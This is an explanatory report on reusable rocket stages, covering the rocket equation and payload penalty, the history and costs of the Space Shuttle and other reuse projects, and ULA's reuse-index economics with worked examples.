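# Reusable rocket stages: how a dismissed technology became routine, and what it shows about forecasting

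## What it takes to bring a rocket stage back

A reusable rocket is one that comes back from space, in whole or in part, and flies again. For most of the space age, nearly every rocket was expendable. It flew once, and its parts fell into the sea or burned up. The main exception was the American Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011 and was very expensive. In December 2015 SpaceX, the launch company run by Elon Musk, landed the lower part, or first stage, of its Falcon 9 rocket after a launch to orbit. It flew a landed stage again in March 2017, and by August 2026 one stage had made 37 flights. Most launch companies, and many government studies, had expected that reusing stages would not pay.

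A rocket bound for orbit is a stack of smaller rockets, or stages. The first stage, or booster, drops away well before orbit, and the upper stage then carries the payload, such as a satellite or crew capsule, on to orbital speed. Recovery means getting a used stage back intact. Refurbishment means inspecting the stage, repairing it and replacing parts before its next flight, which is called a reflight. SpaceX reuses the Falcon 9 booster but discards the upper stage. Full reuse would mean recovering and reflying both.

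### Staging and the rocket equation

A rocket gains speed by throwing mass out of the back. How much speed it gains depends on how fast the exhaust leaves and on how much of the rocket's mass is propellant (fuel plus the oxygen to burn it):

Δv = v_e ln(m0/mf)

Here Δv, pronounced "delta-v", is the change in speed, v_e is the exhaust speed relative to the rocket, m0 is the rocket's mass when the engines start, mf is its mass when they stop, and ln is the natural logarithm. NASA's *ideal rocket equation* uses the same formula but writes m_f for the *full* mass, so its m_f is the m0 used here. The equation leaves out gravity and air drag, which both reduce the speed a real rocket gains on the way up.

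Rocketry is hard because the speed a rocket gains grows only with the logarithm of the ratio of its starting mass to its final mass. Burning off half of the starting mass adds about 0.7 times the exhaust speed, and burning off three quarters adds only 1.4 times.

In round numbers, a booster of roughly Falcon 9's size weighs 25 tonnes empty, holds 410 tonnes of propellant and carries 125 tonnes on top, and its exhaust speed is 3.0 km/s. The stack weighs 560 tonnes at lift-off and 150 tonnes once the propellant is gone, a ratio of 3.73. Multiplying the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.32, by the exhaust speed shows that the booster contributes about 3.95 km/s.

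That is far short of the 7 to 8 km/s a payload needs for orbit, so the 125 t on top must provide the rest. Suppose it consists of 20 t of payload, 100 t of propellant and an upper stage that weighs 5 t empty. The upper stage's exhaust speed is somewhat higher, at 3.4 km/s, because its engine works in near-vacuum. Burning the propellant reduces the mass from 125 t to 25 t, a ratio of 5, which adds 5.47 km/s. The total is 9.42 km/s, about enough for low orbit after losses to gravity and drag.

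If the empty booster stayed attached, the upper stage's engine would have to push an extra 25 t. The upper stage's mass ratio would drop from 5 to 3, the rocket's total velocity change would be only 7.7 km/s, and the payload would not reach orbit. This is why rockets drop their stages. It also creates the problem of reuse, because the booster they must discard is the largest piece of hardware in the stack.

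### The payload penalty

A booster that lands on its engines must save some propellant for the return. Suppose ours keeps 30 t. It then weighs 55 t at separation, the stack's mass falls only to 180 t, and the booster contributes about 3.40 km/s instead of 3.95. The upper stage must make up the missing half a kilometre per second, and because its tank is fixed, it can only do this by carrying less. For the same total of 9.42 km/s, the rocket equation now gives a payload of about 16 t, down from 20 t. The share of carrying capacity lost so that a stage can return is called the payload penalty.

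After separation, the 30 t of propellant push only the empty booster, so the mass ratio is 55 to 25 and the change in speed is about 2.4 km/s. That is more than four times the 0.55 km/s the same propellant would have added on the way up. A returning booster therefore needs far less propellant than a departing one.

Thirty tonnes is about 7% of the booster's propellant. *Re-entry technologies*, an explainer from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), says a landing can require up to 15%. Holding back 60 t, close to that upper figure, cuts the payload in the example to about 13 t, a loss of more than a third. For the real Falcon 9, Spaceflight101's *Falcon 9 & Falcon Heavy Performance Data*, which draws on figures SpaceX released, puts the payload loss at 30 to 35% when the booster lands on a ship at sea and at about half when it flies back to the launch site.

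The main expense of recovering a stage is the cargo the rocket can no longer carry, not the propellant. *SpaceX's Reusable Falcon 9* reported that Musk put the fuel for a whole Falcon 9 flight at $200,000 to $300,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of the rocket.

### Why the booster comes first

Landing legs, steering fins and heat protection all add weight, and how much payload the rocket loses depends heavily on which stage carries that weight. A tonne added to the upper stage goes all the way to orbit, so it reduces the payload by a full tonne. A tonne added to the booster travels only part of the way, as a small fraction of a much heavier stack, so it reduces the payload by only about 120 kg in the worked example.

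Engineers knew long before anyone landed a booster that extra weight on a first stage reduces payload less than the same weight on an upper stage. When the Apollo spacecraft kept gaining weight in the early 1960s, NASA looked for weight to cut from its three-stage Saturn V moon rocket. According to NASA's history *Stages to Saturn*, carrying one more kilogram of payload meant cutting 14 kg from the first stage, four or five from the second, or one from the third. Stiennon and Hoerr (2005), in *The Rocket Company*, a fictional story built on real engineering, give a similar rule that a pound added to the first stage sometimes reduces payload by only a tenth of a pound.

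Speed is the other reason. *Launch Vehicle Recovery and Reuse* (Ragab, Cheatwood and colleagues, 2015), a paper from NASA and SpaceX's rival United Launch Alliance (ULA), puts lower stages at 3 to 6 km/s when they burn out and stages in low orbit at 7 to 8 km/s. The energy that a stage has to shed grows with the square of its speed, so each kilogram carries about six times as much at 7.5 km/s as at 3 km/s. Heating grows even faster. *A Systematic Assessment and Comparison of Reusable First Stage Return Options* (Stappert, Wilken and colleagues, 2019) uses a re-entry formula in which the heat flux at a given air density rises with slightly more than the cube of speed, so it is about sixteen times as high at 7.5 km/s as at 3 km/s.

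To brake with its engine alone, an upper stage would need about 8 t of propellant for every tonne of stage, because it has to cancel 7.5 km/s at an exhaust speed of 3.4 km/s. The 5 t stage in the example would need 40 t, twice the payload it was carrying. Most of the braking therefore has to come from air resistance, so the stage needs a heat shield, and each kilogram of shield reduces the payload by a kilogram. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (2021) reports that by late 2014 SpaceX had judged the extra mass prohibitive and shelved second-stage recovery for the Falcon line.

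### Parachutes, wings and engines

Parachutes are light and have long been in use. The Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came down under them more than 100 miles out to sea, and ships towed them home. But parachutes offer little control over where a stage lands, and seawater damages rocket hardware. Ragab and colleagues describe how crews had to clean the Shuttle boosters, take them apart and refurbish them before the next flight. Catching a stage in the air would keep it out of the water. An American aircraft caught a film capsule from a spy satellite this way in 1960, and a helicopter can catch a load under a steerable parachute. But the heavy-lift helicopter that Ragab and colleagues cite can carry only 36,000 pounds (about 16 t), which is too little for a 25 t booster. ULA proposed to catch only the engines, the most valuable part of the rocket per kilogram.

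Wings let a stage slow down gradually and land on a runway. Their lift keeps it in thin air for longer, which limits heating without an engine burn. The stage still has to get back from where it re-entered, either using its own jet engines or towed by an aircraft that hooks it in mid-air as it glides, a method DLR has patented. The wings, flaps, landing gear and extra heat protection make the stage heavier and more complicated.

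In a propulsive landing, the stage slows and lands with its own engines, which must restart in flight and throttle over a wide range. The stage may make three burns. The boost-back burn turns it toward the launch site, the re-entry burn slows it before the thick air can overheat it, and the landing burn brings it to a stop. Falcon 9's sequence took years of trials to get right. Boost-back demands the largest total impulse of the three, according to *Fuel-optimal Boost-Back Guidance via Successive Convexification with a Terminal Constraint* (2026), because the stage is moving fast away from the launch site. A booster that lands on a ship 500 to 1,500 km offshore can skip that burn.

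Stappert and colleagues estimated that recovering a stage costs about $670,000 per launch with a SpaceX-style barge, against $250,000 with a return to the launch site. By Spaceflight101's figures, a Falcon 9 can lift 15.5 t to a 400 km orbit if its stage lands on a ship, but only 11.7 t if the stage returns to the launch site. If the cost model is roughly right, landing at sea adds nearly four tonnes of capacity for about $420,000 more in ships and crew, a bargain for payloads too heavy for a return to the launch site.

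The mass figures do not clearly favour landing on engines. Stappert and colleagues designed a family of rockets for the same mission, some with winged boosters and some with boosters that land on their engines. The winged boosters had heavier structures but carried no propellant for re-entry, and among the hydrogen-fuelled designs they performed slightly better. Their lead was larger with denser fuels such as kerosene, which Falcon 9 burns. DLR concludes that mass alone is not enough to choose between the two approaches. The advantage of vertical landing is that the stage remains close to an ordinary rocket, with legs and small control surfaces added.

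### Four questions in one objection

People who said reusable boosters would never work did not always mean the same thing. They could have meant at least four things: that physics does not allow reuse, that engineers cannot build a reusable booster, that reuse does not cost less, or that there is not enough demand. Every sceptical claim in the rest of this report falls under one of these four objections.

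The rocket equation allows a booster to be recovered, but recovery reduces the payload the rocket can carry. SpaceX and its critics gave similar estimates of that loss, so their disagreement was not about the rocket equation. Ragab and colleagues, with ULA's interests at stake, assumed a 30% loss for a landing at sea. Inverse's *SpaceX* quotes a later reply in which Musk put the loss at under 40% for recovering both the booster and the fairing, the shell around the payload.

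The engineering question is whether a real stage can reliably restart its engines, steer, survive the heat and land on a small target. Calculations help answer this, but it takes flight tests to settle it. A failed test is weaker evidence than it looks, because it may show only that one design, or one attempt at it, was bad.

Most of the expert doubt concerned cost rather than feasibility. Ragab and colleagues wrote that virtually all earlier studies had found reuse "economically nonviable". They estimated that the Shuttle, whose orbiters flew repeatedly, cost an average of over $1.5 billion a mission. A booster's break-even number is how many flights it must make before reuse is cheaper per kilogram than throwing it away. That number depends on the payload penalty and on the cost of refurbishment, which is very hard to estimate in advance. Stappert and colleagues say that engineers can determine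 the necessary work accurately only after a stage has flown and they have seen what re-entry did to it. Their study lacked such data, so they varied the refurbishment cost from nothing to the full price of a new stage. An honest forecaster before 2015 had to use a similarly wide range, which can support almost any conclusion.

Reusable rockets also have to beat expendable ones on cost, and expendable rockets might have become cheaper too. In the early 1960s Arthur Schnitt of the Aerospace Corporation argued for designing rockets for minimum cost instead of minimum weight. Stiennon and Hoerr describe the result, the "big dumb booster", as a large, crude, inefficient rocket that would, at least in theory, be much cheaper to build and fly.

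A company could land its booster every time, refurbish it cheaply, and still lose money if it had too little to launch. Launch companies have large fixed costs, for factories, launch pads and staff, and spread them over their flight rate, the number of launches per year. Reuse adds to the problem because if each booster flies ten times, the factory builds a tenth as many for the same number of launches, and each new one costs more. The ULA formula for the economics of reuse includes a term for this. Recovery costs also depend on the flight rate. In the model by Stappert and colleagues, going from 15 launches a year to 30 cuts the cost of each barge recovery by about 30%. Analysts disagree about how many launches are enough. A 2024 DLR analysis, which counted development costs, found reusable stages cheaper from as few as three launches a year, far fewer than many sceptics had thought necessary.

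## Reusable launchers before SpaceX, 1957–2001

In 1957, the year of the first satellite, the American rocket maker Convair studied how to recover and refly the booster of its Atlas missile. The work was part of an Air Force study of reusable space boosters that ran until 1965 and covered many kinds of vehicle. Ragab and colleagues begin their history of the subject with this study. Atlas was a sensible candidate because it dropped a section carrying two of its engines partway through its climb and flew on with the third, and that section would have been easier to recover than a complete first stage. Nobody flew a reusable Atlas, so the study left no evidence about whether one would have worked or paid for itself.

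Philip Bono, an engineer who joined Douglas Aircraft in 1960, wanted a rocket that reached orbit in a single stage. His designs included ROOST, ROMBUS and SASSTO, and most of them would have returned from orbit and landed upright on their engines. He left off wings because he thought they were mostly dead weight, and he patented an engine whose nozzle doubled as a heat shield on the way down. Douglas never built any of these rockets.

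A reusable single-stage rocket can reach orbit in principle, but the rocket equation leaves its builders almost no room for error. Hydrogen engines have an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s at best. To gain the 9.42 km/s of the earlier example in one stage, the rocket must weigh 8.5 times as much at lift-off as when its tanks are empty. A 100-tonne rocket therefore weighs just under 12 t in orbit, including its tanks, engines, heat shield, landing gear and payload. If the hardware is meant to weigh 10 t, that leaves less than 2 t for payload, and hardware that is 10% overweight reduces the payload by more than half.

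### What the Shuttle was supposed to cost

NASA first wanted the Space Shuttle to have two piloted, winged stages that would both fly back to a runway and be ready to launch again in as little as two weeks. According to *The Space Shuttle Decision*, a history published by NASA (Heppenheimer 1999), the boosters that two contractors proposed were somewhat larger than a Boeing 747 and weighed about five times as much when fuelled.

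In October 1969, George Mueller, NASA's head of human spaceflight, set the goal of cutting the cost of putting a pound of payload into orbit from about $1,000 on the Saturn V to between $20 and $50. At that rate, a flight carrying 50,000 pounds would cost $1 million to $2.5 million.

Some evidence supported this optimism. Heppenheimer points to the X-15, a piloted rocket plane. Three X-15s made 198 powered flights between 1959 and 1968, sometimes with only six working days between flights, and a modest ground crew handled most of the maintenance. Rocket engines had also proved more durable than required. One J-2, the engine used in the Saturn V's upper stages, ran on the test stand for a total of 6.5 hours over 103 starts without an overhaul. But the X-15 flew far below orbital speed, and the J-2 operated at less than a third of the pressure that NASA planned for the Shuttle's main engine.

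The White House budget office was harder to convince. It discounted future savings at 10% a year, so a dollar saved in 1990 was worth about 16 cents in 1971. In August 1969 it compared the Shuttle with the expendable Titan III. It estimated that the Shuttle would return 1.5% on the money invested at 28 flights a year and 9% at 55 flights a year, still short of the required 10%. This gave the Shuttle's supporters a strong reason to forecast many flights.

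By 1971 the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the Air Force, had forecast 736 flights between 1978 and 1990, based on the missions that NASA, the military and a satellite company hoped to fly. Each extra flight was expected to cost $4.6 million. Even on these figures, launch costs alone would be higher with the Shuttle, at $18.3 billion including development, than with existing rockets, at $14.7 billion.

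All of the projected savings came from the satellites. The Shuttle could carry heavier, simpler ones, and astronauts could repair them in orbit or bring them home, so NASA's contractors expected satellite costs to fall from $43.6 billion to $25.9 billion. The satellites' users did not want this. Joseph McGolrick, a NASA manager, recalled that they regarded an ageing satellite as "effectively, garbage". At the budget office, William Niskanen found the flight forecasts hard to believe, and his colleague Donald Rice called the $4.6 million figure "absurd".

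The budget office accepted that a reusable shuttle was technically possible, but it capped NASA's spending. That left about $1 billion a year for the Shuttle, enough to build the orbiter (the winged craft that carried the crew and cargo) but not a reusable winged booster. NASA moved the orbiter's propellant into an external tank, to be discarded on every flight, and replaced the winged booster with two solid-fuel rockets. These changes reduced development cost, but most such savings raised the cost of each flight, as Heiss and Morgenstern (1972) pointed out in *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*.

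Heiss and Morgenstern worked for Mathematica, a consulting firm under contract to NASA, and their study became the main economic argument for the cheaper design. They assumed 514 flights from 1979 to 1990, or 624 with some extra military missions. At 514 flights, they valued the Shuttle's benefits at $10.2 billion against $7.5 billion to develop and equip it, with future sums discounted at 10%. They put the break-even point at 25 to 30 flights a year and called the economic results "very strong".

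The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reported on this analysis in *Cost-benefit analysis used in support of space shuttle program* (1972). It then examined NASA's own estimates in *Analysis Of Cost Estimates For The Space Shuttle And Two Alternate Programs* (1973). In March 1972 NASA had forecast 581 flights and a saving of $5.2 billion. Thirteen months later, during the audit, NASA sent GAO a new forecast of 779 flights and a saving of $16 billion.

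GAO took the 581-flight estimate, discounted it at 10% and found that the saving disappeared. Up to 1990, the Shuttle programme would cost $14.4 billion, compared with $14.2 billion for existing rockets and $13.4 billion for a new family of expendable ones. The Shuttle became the cheapest option only if the comparison extended to 2020.

GAO also thought NASA's labour assumptions were optimistic. NASA expected to launch the Shuttle with fewer people than it took to launch the smaller, uncrewed Titan IIIC. It expected to maintain the Shuttle with about as many people as the Air Force needed for a C-5A cargo plane, which cost less than half as much to buy. NASA also assumed it would lose no more than one orbiter in the first 1,000 flights, but it lost two in 135. GAO advised Congress to decide on grounds other than economics, and NASA told the auditors that economics was not the Shuttle's main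 justification.

### What it did cost

Before the Shuttle had flown, its projected average cost per launch rose by 73% after inflation between June 1976 and September 1980, according to GAO's *NASA Must Reconsider Operations Pricing Policy To Compensate For Cost Growth*. The flight rate fell even further short of expectations. In *Reusability in NASA Crewed Spaceflight*, Dorney compares a 1982 estimate of 24 launches a year with an actual average of about 4.5 and a peak of nine.

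| Forecast or result | Flights a year |
|---|---|
| Budget office, 1969, lowest and highest cases (Heppenheimer) | 28 and 55 |
| Aerospace Corporation, 1971 (Heppenheimer) | 57 |
| Mathematica, 1972 (Heiss and Morgenstern) | 43 to 52 |
| NASA, March 1972 (GAO) | 48 |
| NASA, April 1973 (GAO) | about 60 |
| 1982 estimate (Dorney) | 24 |
| Actual average and best year (Dorney) | 4.5 and 9 |

The sceptics were right to expect fewer flights than the Shuttle's supporters did, but their estimates were also far too high. Even the lowest case in the budget office's 1969 analysis assumed three times as many flights a year as the Shuttle managed in its best year.

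Dorney puts NASA's 1972 estimate of the shuttle's cost of reaching orbit at about $2,400 per kilogram in 2012 dollars, and the actual cost at about $43,650, some 18 times as much. With a full load of 27,500 kg, the estimate comes to $66 million a flight. Ragab and colleagues calculate an average of over $1.5 billion a mission from the programme's total cost of $209 billion. They also give an incremental cost of $450 million per flight in 2011, which excludes most development costs but is still about seven times NASA's estimate.

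The incremental cost of a flight depends heavily on which expenses are included. GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) reports NASA's average operating cost that year as $413.5 million per flight, but cancelling one flight would have saved only $44.4 million. The other nine-tenths paid for staff and facilities that NASA needed no matter how often the Shuttle flew. The $450 million for 2011 is ten times the 1993 saving, so it presumably includes much of that fixed cost.

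At eight flights a year, the 1993 figures imply fixed costs of roughly $3 billion. Spreading those costs over 50 flights would have cut the cost per flight to about $100 million. The low flight rate therefore accounts for much of the expense, but NASA could not have fixed it just by finding more cargo. Dorney gives the shortest time between two flights of one orbiter as 55 days, compared with two weeks in the original design. If all four orbiters had matched that record every time, the fleet could have made about 26 flights a year, even ignoring the days spent in orbit. That barely reaches the bottom of Mathematica's break-even range. Slow refurbishment raised labour costs and kept NASA from spreading the fixed costs over more flights.

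### Why refurbishment took so long

The orbiter re-entered the atmosphere at orbital speed with an aluminium airframe that could withstand only about 300 °F (150 °C), compared with 650 °F for titanium. Heppenheimer explains that a titanium orbiter would have needed less heat protection and less refurbishment between flights, but a titanium structure could cost up to three times as much to build, and the budget cap favoured aluminium. NASA covered much of the airframe with more than 20,000 silica tiles. Technicians had to inspect each tile after every flight and replace the damaged ones.

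The main engines were harder to reuse than the J-2. In their turbopumps, a red-hot turbine sat two or three feet from the pump it drove, which was full of liquid hydrogen or oxygen hundreds of degrees below zero. The metal expanded and contracted with every firing, which could crack it. NASA at first planned to service the engines in place, but found it more practical to take them out after every flight. Dorney puts the work at more than 20,000 hours of labour over about two months. He thinks the engine's designers put performance ahead of reuse.

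The Space Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters took more work to refurbish because they landed in salt water. NASA discarded the external tank on each flight and bought a new one for the next.

The Shuttle was technically feasible and flew for thirty years, but it failed on cost. The demand that was supposed to bring the cost down never came close to the forecasts.

### DC-X, X-33 and Kistler

Bono died in May 1993. Less than three months later the DC-X, a small rocket that drew on his ideas, took off and landed on its engines. McDonnell Douglas, the successor to his old employer, had built it to test vertical landing for a planned single-stage launcher called the Delta Clipper. NASA took over the project after a series of flights, and an improved version stayed up for 142 seconds and reached 10,300 feet (3.1 km), according to Ragab and colleagues. In July 1996 one of its landing legs failed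 to extend, and the rocket tipped over and burned. NASA ended the project and put its money into a different vehicle, the X-33.

None of the four objections to reuse explains that decision. The DC-X had met most of its builders' goals, and the jammed leg was fixable. Its flights showed that a liquid-fuelled rocket could make a propulsive landing. But it never flew high or fast enough to test supersonic engine restarts or re-entry heating, and it provided almost no evidence about the cost of reflying a working booster.

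Lockheed Martin's X-33 was a reduced-scale test vehicle for VentureStar, a single-stage launcher that would take off upright and land on a runway. In the spring of 2000 its engine, which used an unusual open nozzle known as an aerospike, completed all 14 planned test firings and ran for more than 1,460 seconds in total. The problem was the hydrogen tank, which had to be very large because liquid hydrogen is only a fourteenth as dense as water. It also had to be light because the vehicle had a single stage, so Lockheed Martin made it from composite material. The tank failed in a test that combined extreme cold with structural loads. NASA cancelled the X-33 in 2001, after $1.33 billion of investment and before it had flown.

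Engineering problems stopped the X-33, but its single-stage design had made the engineering far harder than necessary. Every extra tonne of structure on a single-stage rocket reduces the payload by a full tonne, as it does on an upper stage. A company that wanted to reuse only a booster could have used an ordinary metal tank and accepted the extra weight. The tank's failure is therefore weak evidence against booster reuse, though good evidence against VentureStar and later single-stage projects such as Britain's Skylon.

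Kistler Aerospace, a private American company founded in 1993, designed a more conservative rocket, the K-1. Its two uncrewed stages would both come down under parachutes and land on airbags. Mueller, who had announced the Shuttle's cost goal in 1969, ran the company and meant to make money by launching the large fleets of communications satellites that firms such as Iridium and Teledesic had planned. Iridium went bankrupt in 1999, and investors lost interest in the other fleets. Without that demand for launches, Kistler ran out of money with its first rocket partly built and filed for bankruptcy in 2003, so nobody found out whether the K-1 worked or what refurbishment would cost.

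### Europe's studies

The European Space Agency (ESA) spent almost two decades on reusable launchers without building one. Its Winged Launcher Configuration Study, which ran from 1988 to 1994, compared seven proposals and found three of them workable from Europe's launch site at Kourou in French Guiana. In a follow-up programme called FESTIP, ESA looked for a successor to the Ariane 5 rocket that would reach orbit far more cheaply. ESA did not expect the necessary materials, engines and heat protection to be ready before 2005, and FESTIP ended in 1998 with a list of promising concepts and a call for more technology work.

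ESA started a programme in 1999 to develop reusable launcher technology by 2007, but put it on hold after member states disagreed about how to share the work. A replacement programme began in 2004 and finished its first phase in 2006, when Europe was still undecided.

The official obstacle to reuse was engineering, which was a real problem for the designs ESA had chosen to study. Low demand was an equally serious problem. Arianespace, the company that sold Ariane launches, foresaw a need for only about nine Ariane 5 launches a year, at half capacity, for a second-generation satellite constellation, too few to keep a reusable fleet busy. ESA's Marco Caporicci nevertheless warned in 2000 that Europe could lose its market share if someone else, most likely the Americans, made a breakthrough first.

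### The evidence in 2001

In 2001, it was reasonable for a forecaster to demand strong evidence from anyone who said that the next reusable launcher would save money. The only one to enter service had not done so, and it cost far more to fly than its promoters had promised. The projects meant to improve on it had been cancelled, were short of money or existed only as designs.

But the Shuttle was a single, unusual case. It carried a crew, so NASA could not treat the loss of a vehicle as a useful test result. The orbiter was the costliest part to refurbish, and its tiles had to withstand far more heat than a returning booster would. Its engines ran at pressures that a booster designer could avoid. The only boosters that NASA had reused were solid-fuel rockets recovered from the sea, which are poor evidence about a liquid-fuelled stage that lands out of the water.

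Some older evidence was more relevant and more encouraging. Heppenheimer notes that the X-15's performance approached that of a shuttle booster, though not that of an orbiter, and the X-15 had not needed a large number of technicians. The F-1, the kerosene engine of the Saturn V's first stage, was rated for 20 starts, and test engines made as many as 60 with two turbopump parts replaced along the way. Together with the DC-X landings, this evidence suggested that an uncrewed booster could return fit to fly again. It did not show that reflying the booster would be cheap, because the X-15 carried nothing to orbit and the F-1 tests took place on the ground.

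The lesson about flight rates applied almost unchanged to uncrewed boosters, which also have fixed costs, and Kistler's collapse showed how quickly forecast demand could disappear. Even the saving on hardware looked small. NASA conceded to GAO in 1973 that reusing solid boosters on expendable rockets could save $400 million, but this was less than 1% of a programme costing $45.7 billion, most of which was for satellites.

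The record in 2001 therefore gave strong reason to doubt that there would be enough launches for a reusable booster to pay for itself. The evidence that refurbishment would always cost too much was much weaker, because nobody had yet flown a liquid-fuelled booster on an orbital launch and recovered it fit to fly again.

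## The expert case against reusable boosters, 2012–2016

Between 2012 and 2016, the main critics of booster reuse accepted that it was physically possible. Some had engineering doubts, mainly about turning a booster round in flight and its condition after landing, but most of their objections concerned cost and demand.

### The Air Force's reusable booster

In 2012 the US Air Force was considering a Reusable Booster System to replace its expendable Atlas V and Delta IV rockets. An uncrewed, winged booster would release an expendable upper stage at 3.5 to 7 times the speed of sound, turn back under rocket power and glide to a runway. An expert committee examined the plan in the National Research Council's *Reusable Booster System* (2012).

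The Air Force hoped to cut its cost per launch by up to half, and the committee thought this possible in principle. Hardware that flew once had made up about 70% of the recurring launch cost of past expendable rockets, from 55% for the Titan IV to 85% for the Delta II. A booster that flew 50 to 100 times, with an overhaul every 10 flights and new engines every 20, could avoid much of that expense.

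The turn back to the launch site, or "rocketback", was a major engineering worry. The booster would have to fire an engine while propellant sloshed in its nearly empty tanks, throttle it far down because the stage was so light, and cope with exhaust interfering with the airflow around it. The Air Force planned to try the manoeuvre with a small test vehicle in about 2015. The committee judged it too risky to speed up the schedule by skipping the next, mid-sized test vehicle.

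The engine was another large risk. The Air Force wanted a closed-cycle kerosene engine, in which the gas that drives the pumps then burns in the main chamber. It gets up to 10% more out of its propellant than an open-cycle engine, which dumps that gas overboard. But American industry did not fully understand how to keep combustion stable in a closed-cycle engine, and the hot, oxygen-rich gas can damage metal. The National Research Council committee accepted the choice because the booster needed high performance to launch the upper stage and still return. It also expected closed-cycle engines to last longer, since their turbines run at about 700 °F instead of 1,700 °F and collect no soot. Falcon 9 used the simpler open-cycle type, which does produce soot. Musk later called cleaning its turbines "difficult", according to *How much does it cost to launch a reused Falcon 9?*, so the committee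 was right about this drawback, but SpaceX was able to tolerate it.

The committee had little confidence in the cost estimates. The Air Force had assumed eight launches a year, with no commercial customers, and planned to buy only eight boosters for the system's life of about 30 years. Each booster would fly about once a year. With so few orders, the factory would have almost no work, and the cost models largely left out the expense of keeping it and its suppliers going.

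The models also drew mostly on data from expendable rockets, because there was hardly any for uncrewed reusable ones. To estimate the work between flights, analysts began with 188 tasks like those in Shuttle processing and adjusted them for expected improvements. They arrived at a workforce of 307, slightly below the 325 people needed for the expendable Atlas I and II. The committee doubted that this included enough people to inspect and refurbish the boosters.

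In these estimates, slow refurbishment added little to the cost of a launch. If preparing a booster took ten times as many working hours as planned, the total cost rose by only 12%, because eight launches a year left plenty of slack in the schedule. The Shuttle's experience is a reason to doubt the 12% figure, but even a much larger increase would have threatened the plan less than a cheap expendable rocket would.

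According to the Air Force's figures, the reusable booster would recover its development cost soon after entering service in about 2032, if the alternative was to keep buying Atlas Vs and Delta IVs. The committee then repeated the comparison with commercial prices. SpaceX was advertising launches on an expendable Falcon 9 at $54 million, and NASA was paying it about $133 million for each cargo flight to the International Space Station. Compared with either price, the reusable booster would never recover its development cost.

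The committee named commercial activity as the greatest cost uncertainty in the business case. It noted that comparing the Air Force's own booster with Falcon 9 was uneven, because the Air Force would have to pay to develop its booster but not Falcon 9. The cost model also drew on government-led programmes and might not fit an entrepreneurial company. The committee's analysis gave good reason to doubt a government booster that flew eight times a year, but it was much weaker evidence about a company that already had a cheap rocket and wanted to land part of it.

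### ULA's reuse index

ULA, the joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin that built the Atlas V and Delta IV, put the cost objection into a formula. George Sowers of ULA posted it on an online spaceflight forum in April 2015, and Ragab and colleagues based their economic argument on it. His reuse index, I, is the cost per kilogram of launching on a reusable rocket divided by the cost per kilogram on the expendable version. Reuse saves money when the index is below 1. Pepermans (2019), in *Reusable Rocket Upper Stage*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, derives it as follows, with the terms rearranged slightly here:

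I = p [ (1 − k) + k ( F/n + C(RHW)/(n·C(B)) + C(RR)/C(B) ) ]

- p is the payload of the expendable rocket divided by the payload of the reusable one.
- k is the cost of building the hardware to be reused, as a share of the total cost of an expendable launch.
- n is the number of times that hardware flies.
- F is the factor by which each booster becomes more expensive because the factory builds fewer.
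- C(B) is the cost of building the hardware to be reused.
- C(RHW) is the cost of recovery equipment that also flies again.
- C(RR) is the cost, on every flight, of recovery, refurbishment and any recovery equipment that gets used up.

F depends on the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. Pepermans assumes 10%. At that rate, building a tenth as many boosters makes each one cost about 40% more, so F is 1.4 when n is 10.

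Suppose an expendable launch costs $100 million and carries 10 t, which is $10 million a tonne. The booster accounts for $45 million of the cost. Recovering it reduces the payload by 30%, and each recovery and refurbishment costs 18% of the price of a new booster. For simplicity, this example leaves out any reused recovery equipment.

If the booster flies ten times, its construction costs $45 million × 1.4 ÷ 10, or $6.3 million, per flight. Recovery and refurbishment add $8.1 million, and the other $55 million stays the same. The launch costs $69.4 million but carries only 7 t, so each tonne costs $9.9 million. The index is 0.99, meaning that flying the booster ten times reduces the cost per tonne by 1%.

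These inputs are illustrative, but they reproduce ULA's main result. Ragab and colleagues found that a booster landing on a barge had to fly ten times to break even, and that one returning to the launch site never would. They cautioned that the results were only as accurate as the inputs, which were best estimates from ULA's data and what SpaceX had published.

Tory Bruno, ULA's chief executive, repeated the ten-flight claim at a conference in April 2016, the week after SpaceX first landed a booster at sea. According to FlightGlobal, he said that breaking even was "pointless" because the purpose was to save money, and that a booster would have to fly about 15 times to be worthwhile. In the example above, 15 flights would save about 3%.

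### How the inputs decide the answer

More favourable inputs give a very different result. Suppose the booster accounts for 70% of the launch cost, recovery and refurbishment cost 10% as much as a new booster, and building fewer boosters does not make each one more expensive. With the same 30% payload loss, the index is 1.03 at two flights and 0.86 at three.

The table compares these favourable inputs with the ULA-like ones from the example, and F rises with the number of flights. For a return to the launch site, it uses a payload loss of 60%, the upper figure in *Performance Efficient Launch Vehicle Recovery and Reuse* (Reed, Ragab and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up from ULA and NASA.

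| Flights per booster | ULA-like inputs, 30% payload loss | ULA-like inputs, 60% payload loss | Favourable inputs, 30% payload loss | Favourable inputs, 40% payload loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.20 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 2.02 | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 1.86 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.74 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 1.67 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Reed and colleagues say that payload loss affects the index more than anything else. In the example, the booster's share of launch cost, k, matters at least as much. The index is 0.99 in the ULA-like case at ten flights. Raising k from 0.45 to 0.7 lowers it to 0.75, while cutting the payload loss from 30% to 20% lowers it to 0.87. Reducing refurbishment to 10% of the cost of a new booster lowers it only to 0.94, and setting F to 1 lowers it to 0.97.

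Even a booster that flew forever and needed no work between flights would save only its own share of the launch cost, k. If recovery reduces the payload by a larger fraction than k, reuse can never lower the cost per kilogram. Reed and colleagues put a third of the launch cost in operations and 30% of the hardware cost in the upper stage, which leaves a little under half for the booster. With those figures, a booster whose recovery reduces the payload by 60% can never break even. With the favourable inputs, it would break even after 24 flights, or after six if the loss were 50%.

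Bruno told the conference that reusing a booster at no cost might take 25 to 30% off the price of a launch. If reuse could save no more than that, a booster that lost 30% of its payload capacity would not break even after ten flights or any other number. He may have meant a booster that flew only a few times, or his figures may not have come from the index.

The value of k differs between companies. It is low where the upper stage, launch operations and overheads are expensive, because reusing the booster doesn't reduce those costs. ULA could therefore have been right about its own rockets but wrong about SpaceX's.

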